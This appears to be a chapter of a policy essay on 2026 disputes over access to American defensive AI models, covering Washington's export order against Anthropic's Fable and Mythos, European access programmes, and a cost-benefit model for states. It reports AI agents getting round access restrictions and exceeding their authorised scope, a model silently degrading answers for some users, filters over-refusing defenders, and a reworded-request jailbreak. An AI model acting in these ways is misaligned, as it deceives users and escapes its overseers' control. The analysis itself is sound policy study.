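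Anthropic disputed most of this account. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), it said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said it had never refused to fix anything. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

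Anthropic later tested other models with the technique from Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

The same blog post quotes a statement about the experiment from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request. She said the researchers took open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted others. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but agreed when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its fixes into scripts that test the patches. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

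On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, because a capability that many other models share is a poor reason to withdraw one of them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call". But S&P Global (2026), which covered the hearing, reports no findings from that evaluation.

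The government's worry was reasonable. Filters were the main safeguard between the public and a model that Anthropic itself considered dangerous, and the company had said that someone would probably find a way to bypass them broadly in the end. An official who hears that the filters have failed once cannot quickly tell how badly. That is a good reason to pause access for a few days while experts investigate, but a weaker reason to require a licence for every foreigner or to cut off Mythos 5, whose few users were meant to be defenders.

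### Why lawyers called the order new

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Kessler said such letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

The letter rested on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before.

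Mayer Brown's lawyers found three unprecedented things in the letter. First, Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Second, it had never treated remote use of a model as an export. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told cloud companies that customers who use software remotely, without receiving the code, are not importing it. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought it had none. Third, the letter covered every foreigner, including a Canadian working in San Francisco, whereas the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries.

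The procedure was also very different from the one Kaspersky went through. Kaspersky had months to answer Commerce's proposed ban, and its American customers got 100 more days of updates after the decision. Anthropic had an afternoon, and its customers had no notice.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The requirement remained in place for Fable 5. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the exemption let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but they did not include foreign operators of power grids and hospitals.

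Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced the change, it said it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. In a 1 July update, it said access to both models was restored but did not mention those partners.

According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. In its own list, the company went further, promising officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, its threat intelligence reports before publication, and computing power for government research. It also promised to take part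 in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

These commitments are sensible from an American point of view. A foreign ministry might be less comfortable with them because Anthropic, which reads its logs, now deals more regularly with Washington, although the published terms do not require Anthropic to hand over flaws in customers' systems.

The letter of 30 June also reserved the department's right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the letter contains no criteria for doing so, no right to notice or a hearing, and no protection for customers. Spencer Fane is a law firm with an interest in the matter because it represented Legion, a legal technology company that sued the government on 23 June over the loss of Fable 5.

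Legion, which has employees in Canada, argued that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful. In a separate dispute, federal judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had unlawfully labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and wrote of an "empty invocation of national security", Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The decision shows that American courts can check such claims, but it came months into the dispute, which would be too late for a customer in the middle of an attack.

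Commerce has since claimed power over remote access to chips, though not models, in a published rule. The rule, effective from 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Remote Access Security Act had still not become law. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also removed the Biden administration's control on the weights of the most advanced models, which the next administration had declined to enforce. Foreign customers can therefore read the rules on chips in advance, but the only warning of another order against a model may be a private letter to the company that runs it.

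### When the company itself stops

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause in training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, after its agents had again got round restrictions on what they could reach. Inference means running a trained model, so read literally, the pause could have covered a defensive agent working for a customer. However, the Associated Press reported it as a pause in training, and there is no clear sign that outside defenders lost anything they were already using. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, so defenders did lose a possible upgrade.

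The pause still matters to a state that might rely on such a product. If OpenAI found the same fault in agents already working for customers, the responsible course would be to stop them, and a hospital using one for defence would lose that protection the same day.

Governments can also get a company to restrict access without issuing an order. In late June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request and delayed the public release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

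Companies can also reduce a service without ending it. On 11 June, the day before the export order, Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been silently limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy the technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* cites this as a reason allies might hesitate to adopt American models. The episode is that month's closest parallel to the Commerce Department's complaint that Kaspersky could quietly withhold new detection rules from chosen customers. Anthropic was trying to protect its own technology, and the restriction came to light within days of the model's release, but an affected customer would have seen only a model that performed worse than expected.

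### When a safety filter refuses a defender

Hugging Face turned to open models in July because it could not use hosted ones to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents. Its engineer Lewis Tunstall told Ibrahim that frontier models "automatically blocked all of our requests", but did not name them.

Filters have trouble with defensive security work because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. An engineer investigating a break-in pastes in the intruder's code and asks what it does, which flaw it uses and what else it could reach. According to Anthropic, Fable's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as a request to find vulnerabilities, and some that are probably innocent. Anthropic set Fable 5 to block a much wider range of probably innocent requests than earlier models did.

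After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, and acknowledged that it would also block harmless coding requests more often. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Foreign customers who regained access to Fable in July therefore got a version that refused more often, partly because of a dispute between Anthropic and Washington.

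This kind of refusal differs from what Commerce feared from Kaspersky because the same filter applies to every customer, and a customer who is refused knows at once and can look elsewhere. The main drawback is that the filter is most likely to interfere during an attack, when the customer has the least time to set up a replacement. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and it has the engineers to run them, but a regional hospital probably does not. The agents attacking Hugging Face, meanwhile, were running with reduced safeguards.

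A provider could also use the filter to disguise a deliberate restriction. If it blocked one ministry's requests somewhat more often than everyone else's, the ministry would have difficulty telling this from ordinary caution. To address mistaken refusals, Anthropic vets defenders in advance and gives those it trusts the less restricted Mythos 5. That helps a foreign state only if the company accepts it as a partner and the American government does not object.

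### Reactions abroad

Washington reportedly refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request to exempt British people and companies from the June order. An administration official told the *New York Post* that exempting another country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical". Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes how politicians elsewhere in Europe concluded that they needed their own models. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky wanted the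 EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told the other G7 leaders that the episode showed the danger of relying on American models.

Some Americans argued that the order had damaged American interests. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton business school, told Nolan that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but would encourage allies to reduce their dependence later. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, objected in the Council on Foreign Relations article that the order wasted time. He argued that defenders should be using the best models to fix as many flaws as they can before China has equivalents, which he expected in three to eight months. Alex Stamos, a well-known security executive, said companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers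 and deploying open-weight models. He was not neutral, having organised the open letter against the order. No figures show how much business moved.

Defenders of the order can answer that it lasted less than three weeks, that Washington had a security reason, and that Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. Sacks said from the start that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, and it ended after a fix. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubts that Europe should spend heavily to match the best American models if the gap is only a few percentage points. Anthropic's own tests of the Amazon report suggest that the gap in June was small for much everyday security work.

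The short length of the cutoff is more reassuring for Americans than for foreigners. American operators of critical infrastructure started getting Mythos 5 back after two weeks, while allied governments had no equivalent route. The cutoff was also short because the company could negotiate with the Commerce Department every day and had an obvious fix to offer. A foreign government in a dispute with Washington over trade or a court case might have no such fix. S&P Global reported that Kessler told Congress BIS has the means to restrict models whose developers skip the voluntary process, set up by Trump in June, for showing models to the government before release. No published rule limits how long such a restriction could last.

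## What governments accepted from American AI firms in 2026

European governments spent much of the spring of 2026 asking an American company for a security tool that it would not give them. With Kaspersky and Huawei, governments had argued about whether to keep a foreign supplier out, but this time the supplier decided who got access. How governments tried to obtain the American models, and how they then used them, is better evidence of how much foreign defensive AI they will accept than their speeches about sovereignty. In the best-documented cases, they used the models to look for flaws in software and let people decide whether to change anything.

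### Europe's exclusion from Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, some in code decades old. CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions, cites an Anthropic test on the Firefox browser in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Mythos Preview wrote a working attack 181 times in several hundred attempts, while its predecessor did so twice. Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic gave it to twelve launch partners and more than 40 other organisations under Project Glasswing, for defensive work only.

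Most of these organisations were American and none was based in the EU, according to Semafor's *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states then demanded access. The Next Web reported that they had learned Mythos was finding flaws in systems European banks and governments used every day, while no European institution could see the findings.

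Their complaint shows a limit to what a state can achieve by refusing foreign AI. Banks and ministries around the world run much of the same software, so an American company can find the weaknesses in a European bank's systems even if the bank is not its customer. Techzine reported that Anthropic later met part of the complaint by letting its partners share findings with outsiders such as regulators.

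Other suppliers saw an opening. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reports that OpenAI said in May it would give the EU access to its latest model, and that the French company Mistral was reportedly discussing a security model with European banks. It adds that three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. This timing suggests that a government's standing in Washington could matter as much as its security needs, though it does not prove that the meeting secured the access.

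### Three months of talks over ENISA

In late May Anthropic offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Early reports treated this as ENISA joining Glasswing, but the agency didn't get the model for more than three months. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access. The American export order of June interrupted the talks, and after Washington eased it, foreign institutions were still unsure what access they could have.

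Bloomberg did not report what the two sides disagreed about. One likely subject is how much Anthropic would learn about the EU's systems under its 30-day retention rule. The company relaxed that rule in September, the month ENISA got access, though the timing may be a coincidence.

On 10 September Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was "testing it now". The agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Regnier said that ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, did not have 5.1 either. The report does not make clear whether Anthropic or the American government made that decision.

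Being one version behind probably matters little to a defender looking for old flaws in old code, because less capable models can find many of them too. It matters more when attackers have something newer. If the British report is right, even one of Washington's closest intelligence allies could not count on getting the current version, so a state with weaker ties can expect to wait at least as long.

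After a long negotiation and the June cutoff, ENISA still accepted the older model and began work. The commitment was small. Unlike a power company that relies on a product to detect intruders, an agency testing it can stop at any time without leaving a network undefended.

### Glasswing's partners in other countries

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new partner organisations in more than 15 countries. They included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The announcement did not name the organisations or the countries, so outsiders could not tell which governments had approved the arrangement or even knew of it.

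This is the programme's furthest reach into critical infrastructure abroad, but the announcement mostly describes work on code rather than on running systems. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations use, and Anthropic says a compromise of any partner's codebase could be catastrophic. Many existing partners were using the model to write patches and to check programs before release. Anthropic also listed automated threat detection and response among the uses of such models, but did not say that any partner used Mythos for it.

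Glasswing also reversed the usual direction of inspection. In Banbury, British engineers examined Huawei's products before operators installed them. Under Glasswing, each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, because a thief who stole a defender's password could also use the model to find flaws. The precaution is sensible, but it requires applicants outside the United States to disclose something about their own security to an American company. Anthropic said it had worked closely with the US government, among others, in the weeks before the expansion.

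### OpenAI's Daybreak programme abroad

OpenAI launched a rival programme, Daybreak, on 11 May. It uses AI agents to find, confirm and help fix software flaws, ideally while programmers are still writing the code, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities*. Daybreak reached more publicly identified governments than Glasswing did, although most information about its use abroad comes from OpenAI.

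OpenAI says it supplies advanced cybersecurity models to NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks, and that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a month. That figure is a peak, and it counts raw input and output, so it may include the same material sent many times as an agent works through a task. Assessing the risk would require knowing whether NATO sent public code, private code or records from its own networks, which cannot be determined from the token count.

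NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia also used Daybreak in its 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, where participants built AI agents for cyber operations and worked alongside them. The agents did act, but in an exercise that emphasised human oversight.

OpenAI also lists ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland as users. CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in RouterOS, the router software made by the Latvian company MikroTik. Its researchers directed the work and tested each finding on real devices. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. The models therefore helped against a real threat, but they did so by analyzing a commercial product that anyone can buy.

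Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. OpenAI says the aim is to help Ukrainian teams find flaws and develop and test fixes. This is probably more sensitive than the Polish work, because the software behind public services is often private and its weaknesses would be valuable to Russia. Ukraine accepted the tool even though it had good reason to doubt American reliability, since Washington had stopped sharing intelligence with it for about a week in March 2025. As with Huawei, the threat a government fears most, which for Ukraine is Russia, seems to matter more than the general possibility of losing a supplier.

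These recipients are American allies or, in Ukraine's case, depend heavily on American support, so their choices are a poor guide to what India, the Gulf monarchies or the states of Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia would accept. Many of those governments kept Huawei and Kaspersky, which might mean that they worry less about foreign suppliers in general, or only that they worry less about Chinese and Russian ones.

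### What the European scans found

ENISA used an OpenAI model to examine the code of an EU software project and found four flaws. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking software flaws. According to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*, the program did not check whether someone had already used an account-recovery link. An attacker with an old link could have reset the password and taken over the account. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and developers have fixed all four.

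OpenAI says that a joint report by ENISA and CERT-EU in November described a larger review, which scanned 27 software projects with several frontier models, including its own. The projects' maintainers had assessed 88 of the potential issues and confirmed 95 percent, or about 84, as genuine.

This rate is impressive, since false alarms are one of the main objections to automated scanning. But it covers only the issues that maintainers had assessed, and a scan of 27 projects may well have produced more. If maintainers looked at the clearest reports first, or if European analysts discarded weak ones before sending them on, the models' raw output would be less accurate than the figure suggests. The rate also combines all the models tested, so it can't be credited to OpenAI's alone. It doesn't count the flaws the models missed, which matter most to a state worried that a supplier might withhold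 some.

Glasswing's record is less encouraging. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, analysed Anthropic's public figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By 2 November Anthropic counted 37,966 findings, but its public register listed only 7,349. Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn reports, which left 5,276 distinct flaws. Of these, 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers, 193 were waiting to be reported, and 217 had been fixed. Only 15 of the fixes had come since September.

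The register may understate the benefit, because a company that uses Mythos on its own private code has no obvious reason to list the repairs there. Still, Anthropic says it is limited by the number of people available to check findings, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. That is far worse than the European review's result, although one maintainer's experience of a single, heavily examined program may not be typical.

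Because of the backlog, an American company knows of thousands of unrepaired flaws in software used around the world. The maintainers know of most of them too, but the ministries and utilities that run the software generally don't. Faster repair would reduce this advantage more than refusing to use American models would, but European repair is slow. In ENISA's survey, 45 percent of IT service management providers took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

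### How deep the access went

With one partial exception, the evidence fits the idea that governments will send code to a foreign model but will not let it act on live infrastructure. The evidence has several gaps. The table shows what each user gave the model and who decided what to do with the result.

| User | What the model worked on | Who acted on the result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA, with an OpenAI model | Code of an EU project, including an open-source program | Developers, who fixed the flaws | Clubic and OpenAI |
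| ENISA and CERT-EU, several models | 27 software projects | Maintainers, who assessed the findings | OpenAI |
| CERT Polska | A commercial router's software | Polish researchers and the manufacturer | OpenAI |
| Ukraine's digital ministry | Software for civilian infrastructure | Ukrainian teams | OpenAI |
| Glasswing partners abroad | Mainly their own code | The partners | Anthropic |
| NATO's communications agency | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
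| ENISA and CERT-EU, monitoring | EU institutions, continuously | Not disclosed | Clubic |

The last row is the partial exception. Clubic reports that ENISA and CERT-EU have used advanced models since July to monitor the EU's institutions continuously, while they wait for a testing platform of their own. If those models process logs or network traffic, their access goes well beyond code review. But Clubic does not say what data the models receive, which models they are or whose computers they run on. The monitoring could also consist of repeated scans of public websites. The claim is a single sentence in one news article, so it is weak evidence about European policy.

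None of these cases shows a government letting a foreign model change a live system without a person's approval, but a government that had done so would have good reason to keep it quiet. Private operators may also have gone further than ministries, because a company needn't announce that it has bought a security product with an AI agent inside it.

Even where governments do hold back, distrust of the United States may not be the reason. In early 2026, CERT-EU built its own system for testing applications, using publicly available models. Several AI agents examine a program, each specialising in one kind of flaw and adding what it learns to a shared store of knowledge. When the system confirms a flaw, it writes a patch and can submit it for inclusion in the program's code. CERT-EU still advises organisations to keep a person involved in decisions about exploiting and disclosing flaws, and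 to review and test patches before using them. It says models report flaws that don't exist, misjudge the severity of flaws and propose repairs that cause new problems, which would be reasons for the same caution with a European model.

At the end of 2026 the EU is due to start three large projects on AI for monitoring, detection, response and "self-healing" of digital systems under attack. The EU therefore wants AI that can act on live networks, and it is funding that work under a European programme while its agencies use American models mainly to find flaws. It may trust its own suppliers with deeper access, or it may be that nobody's agents are good enough yet. The projects are too new to show which explanation is right.

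Pressure to let AI act on its own will grow in any case. According to Help Net Security's account of ENISA's 2026 assessment, some providers of critical services may be pushed into autonomous patching because their internal approvals take too long. Attackers can now turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within days, sometimes hours. But automated updates can break systems, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024, and checking AI-written patches may become another bottleneck. Smaller organisations will probably struggle most, and they are also the least able to check what a foreign agent is doing.

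### The EU's action plan of July 2026

The European Commission published its own response, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 7 July, a week after Washington lifted the June order. The plan starts from the complaint that access to the best models depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". It proposes both to improve Europe's access to those models and to reduce its need for them.

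The Commission and ENISA are to write a "blueprint" by the end of 2026 that suggests how a company should decide which European bodies may use a restricted model. It will include criteria for different kinds of organisation, from national authorities to operators of critical infrastructure, and security conditions to keep the model from leaking through European users. The Commission will also look into buying access jointly with member states.

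The blueprint will not place new obligations on AI companies. It could help a company that wants to serve Europe but does not know whom to trust there, a problem that may have been part of the trouble over ENISA. Europe could not use it to force an unwilling company to sell, or to force the US government to let a willing one sell.

Under the plan, the blueprint should set out what the EU will do if a provider or a foreign authority restricts or removes access to a model. The plan does not list those measures, and the useful ones are hard to arrange in an emergency. A contract with a second American supplier would protect Europe if Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew a model for its own reasons, but a broad enough order from Washington would cut off both suppliers.

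Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most advanced models. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and ask it to restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the rules on systemic risk. A European hospital could therefore in principle lose its defensive AI because of a Commission decision, though it could at least complain to European courts and representatives.

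ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also to build a secure platform by the end of 2026 on which operators can test AI models for cybersecurity. It will include "cyber ranges", simulated copies of networks such as those of a power company, so that nobody has to expose a real one. Participants will bring their own access to the models and pay their own costs. The platform should help operators find out whether an agent makes dangerous mistakes, but it is less suited to finding a hidden trigger.

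Under the plan, Europe must be able to rely on its own AI for sensitive uses, including defence. This resembles Britain's attempt to keep Huawei out of the core of its mobile networks while allowing it at the edge. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen said Europe "cannot rely only on non-European solutions" for capabilities critical to its security. The word "only" implies that Europe will keep relying on them for some time.

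The reason is the cost of building a European alternative. The EU expects to have invested about €200 million in AI for cybersecurity and in the security of AI by the end of its current budget period. The Commission estimates that Europe's own frontier models would cost hundreds of billions of euros, most of which would have to come from private investors. It has given one consortium computing time to develop an open European model, and is working with France and Germany on a joint research effort. The plan warns that Europe will otherwise remain a "vulnerable user" of systems "that others can suddenly switch off". That warning is fair, but the sums committed so far are small compared with the Commission's estimate.

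ANSSI, the French agency that approved the S3NS cloud service, also has access to OpenAI's models. Its head, Vincent Strubel, told Clubic in June that ANSSI's cloud certification counters the risk of a "kill switch" but does not guarantee access to the technology if a government blocks its export. He wanted national or European alternatives but said that aiming for complete self-sufficiency would make no sense.

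In the meantime, the plan advises operators of critical infrastructure to start using the AI already available, including open-source models. This advice does not distinguish between open models by country of origin, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Member states are still negotiating a law that could force telecoms operators to remove Chinese equipment. Without further guidance, an operator could remove Huawei's antennas and use a Chinese model to check the software in their replacements.

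## Terms on which a state could accept a foreign AI defender

A government deciding whether to let a foreign AI system defend its networks has to weigh the attacks the system would stop against the harm that the supplier, or the supplier's home state, could do. A simple formula shows what the decision depends on. The government should accept if

(f − f0)A > pL + wC

Here A is the yearly loss that outside attackers would cause if nobody stopped them. The foreign tool prevents a share f of that loss, and the best alternative, such as a domestic product or an open-weight model, prevents a share f0. The yearly chance that the tool's home state abuses its access for surveillance or sabotage is p, and L is the loss if it does. The yearly chance that the tool is withdrawn is w, and C is the cost of losing it. The left side is the extra protection the tool gives, and the right side is the expected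 yearly cost of depending on it.

### Two examples with invented figures

The figures in these examples are invented and show only how the terms interact. Suppose attackers would cost a state 100 a year. An American agent with administrator's passwords would prevent 40 percent of that and the best alternative 25 percent, so the agent's extra protection is worth 15. Each year, a 1 percent chance of abuse that would cost 1,000 adds an expected cost of 10, and a 10 percent chance of a withdrawal that would cost 40 adds 4. The state gains 15 for an expected cost of 14, so it should accept, though only narrowly. If the chance of abuse is 2 percent, the expected cost rises to 24 and the state should refuse.

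No government can measure the chance of secret abuse closely enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent. So two governments with the same engineering advice could reach opposite decisions, much as governments did over Huawei, because one trusts Washington slightly more.

Now suppose the state sends the supplier only code and receives only reports of flaws and proposed patches. The tool prevents 35 percent of the loss, so its extra protection is worth 10. The loss from abuse stays at 1,000, because the supplier's home state could learn of unfixed flaws and use them in an equally damaging attack, though it would have to carry out the attack itself. But the chance of abuse falls to 0.1 percent because the supplier has no access to the network, so the expected loss is 1 a year. Withdrawal would cause a loss of only 10, because installed patches keep working, and that also comes to 1 a year. The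 state therefore gains 10 against a total expected loss of 2.

Compared with findings and patches, deep access adds 5 in protection but 12 in expected cost, which reduces the net gain from 8 to 1. With everything else unchanged, deep access becomes the better choice only if attackers would cause losses of more than 240 a year. A state under constant heavy attack therefore has more reason than most to hand over control.

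### How good the alternative is

The answer is just as sensitive to f0. If the alternative prevented 30 percent of the loss instead of 25, deep access would be worth only 10 in the first example, and the state should refuse it.

Open-weight models are the most likely alternative for most states. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the British and American tests of one such model, China's Kimi K3. In a test on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

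These results probably overstate the difference a defender would notice. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, but paying customers get filters that can refuse their requests, as Hugging Face found. The tests also measured attacking, and Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive work, such as sorting logs, writing detection rules and reviewing code, does not need the strongest model. They still call a weaker model "a floor, not parity", because some attackers will have better ones.

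The formula does not include prices, which can determine a poor state's choice. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that computers to run models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that testing models and training staff would cost tens of millions a year. A state that cannot afford these costs has a lower f0 than the technology would allow.

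### What changes in a crisis

Yearly averages are misleading because abuse and withdrawal become more likely in a crisis, when the state most needs protection. Suppose one year in ten is a crisis year. In an ordinary year, the chance of abuse is 0.5 percent and the chance of withdrawal is 5 percent. In a crisis year, they are 5.5 and 55 percent. The averages are still 1 and 10 percent, as in the first example, but the expected loss is 7 in an ordinary year and 77 in a crisis year. Even if attacks triple during the crisis, the extra protection is worth only 45. The state should use the tool only in ordinary years, but it cannot know in advance which year will bring a crisis, and giving up the tool in a hurry does about as much harm as having it withdrawn.

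The risk depends largely on who the crisis is with. Poland mainly fears Russia, and in a war with Russia it could expect Washington to be on its side. India and the Gulf monarchies have to allow for a dispute with Washington, which would make abuse and withdrawal more likely at the same time. Allies face some risk too, since the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, during its war with Russia.

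A home state can also benefit from its position without doing anything. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman have described how a state at the centre of a global network can cut others off from it or watch what passes through it, and Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to AI. A government that knows its hospitals rely on an American agent may make concessions in a trade dispute before anyone mentions the agent. The formula leaves out such concessions, although the government could make them in any year.

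### Four forms of help

The chances of abuse and withdrawal depend on how the state receives the help. A supplier could send finished patches, offer a hosted model, or license its closed weights to an operator inside the recipient state. The state could also download an open-weight model without dealing with the supplier. The table shows which harms remain possible with each option.

| Form of help | Surveillance | Sabotage | Withdrawal |
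|---|---|---|---|
| Finished patches | Little if the code is public; if it is private, the supplier sees the code and its flaws | A harmful patch, which engineers can check first, or a flaw left out of the report | New patches stop; installed ones keep working |
| Hosted model | Open: everything the model reads goes to the provider | Open: the provider can change answers or commands for one customer | Open: protection can end within hours |
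| Closed weights run locally | Closed if the operator controls outgoing connections | A hidden trigger, possibly in a copy made for one state | The copy keeps working; new versions may stop |
| Open-weight model run locally | Closed on the same condition | A hidden trigger, but in a file that everyone receives | The copy keeps working; the developer may not publish later versions |

None of the four rules out sabotage. Patches come closest, because engineers can read a patch before installing it but cannot read a model's weights. Open weights have a modest advantage over a licensed copy, because a supplier that wanted to harm one state would have to put the trigger in a file that researchers everywhere can study, though attackers can study it too.

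A distrustful state could combine two of these forms. It could send public and less sensitive code to the strongest foreign model and accept its patches. For logs and live systems, it could run an open-weight model on its own computers. The state would give up some protection on the live network, but that is where the foreign model's access would be most dangerous. European agencies seem to be moving towards something similar.

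### Why providers keep their weights

Running a closed-weight model on their own hardware would suit many recipients best, since they would get the strongest model and keep their data. Providers have good reasons to refuse, because a leading model is a company's most valuable asset and anyone who copies the weights has it permanently. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) points out that companies may even limit what customers can do with a hosted model to stop them imitating it.

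The other worry is that the model could be used for attacks. A model that finds flaws in the software of one country's waterworks can find them in a neighbouring country's, and whoever holds the weights can remove the model's safeguards with further training. The provider would also lose the stored prompts that help it spot misuse. Even if the company agreed to the transfer, the American government might object. The Biden administration's export controls on weights, since abandoned, would have given preferential treatment to only eighteen close allies, and officials could still restrict a particular transfer with a private letter.

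Engineers have proposed hardware that might satisfy both sides. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices built into AI computers that could check and enforce agreed rules about how those computers are used. A provider could send a model irreversibly to another state's devices, and the recipient could use it in private. This would protect the recipient against surveillance and withdrawal, and give the provider some protection against theft. But the recipient would have to trust the makers of the hardware, and American companies design most advanced AI chips. The hardware also would not remove a hidden trigger in the model's weights.

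### Help in exchange for giving up frontier AI

Some proposals for governing AI would use access to the technology as a reward. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes an international "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them. It suggests offering membership to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also considers sharing technology to attract states that are not at the forefront. One model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises its bargain, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and work towards disarmament.

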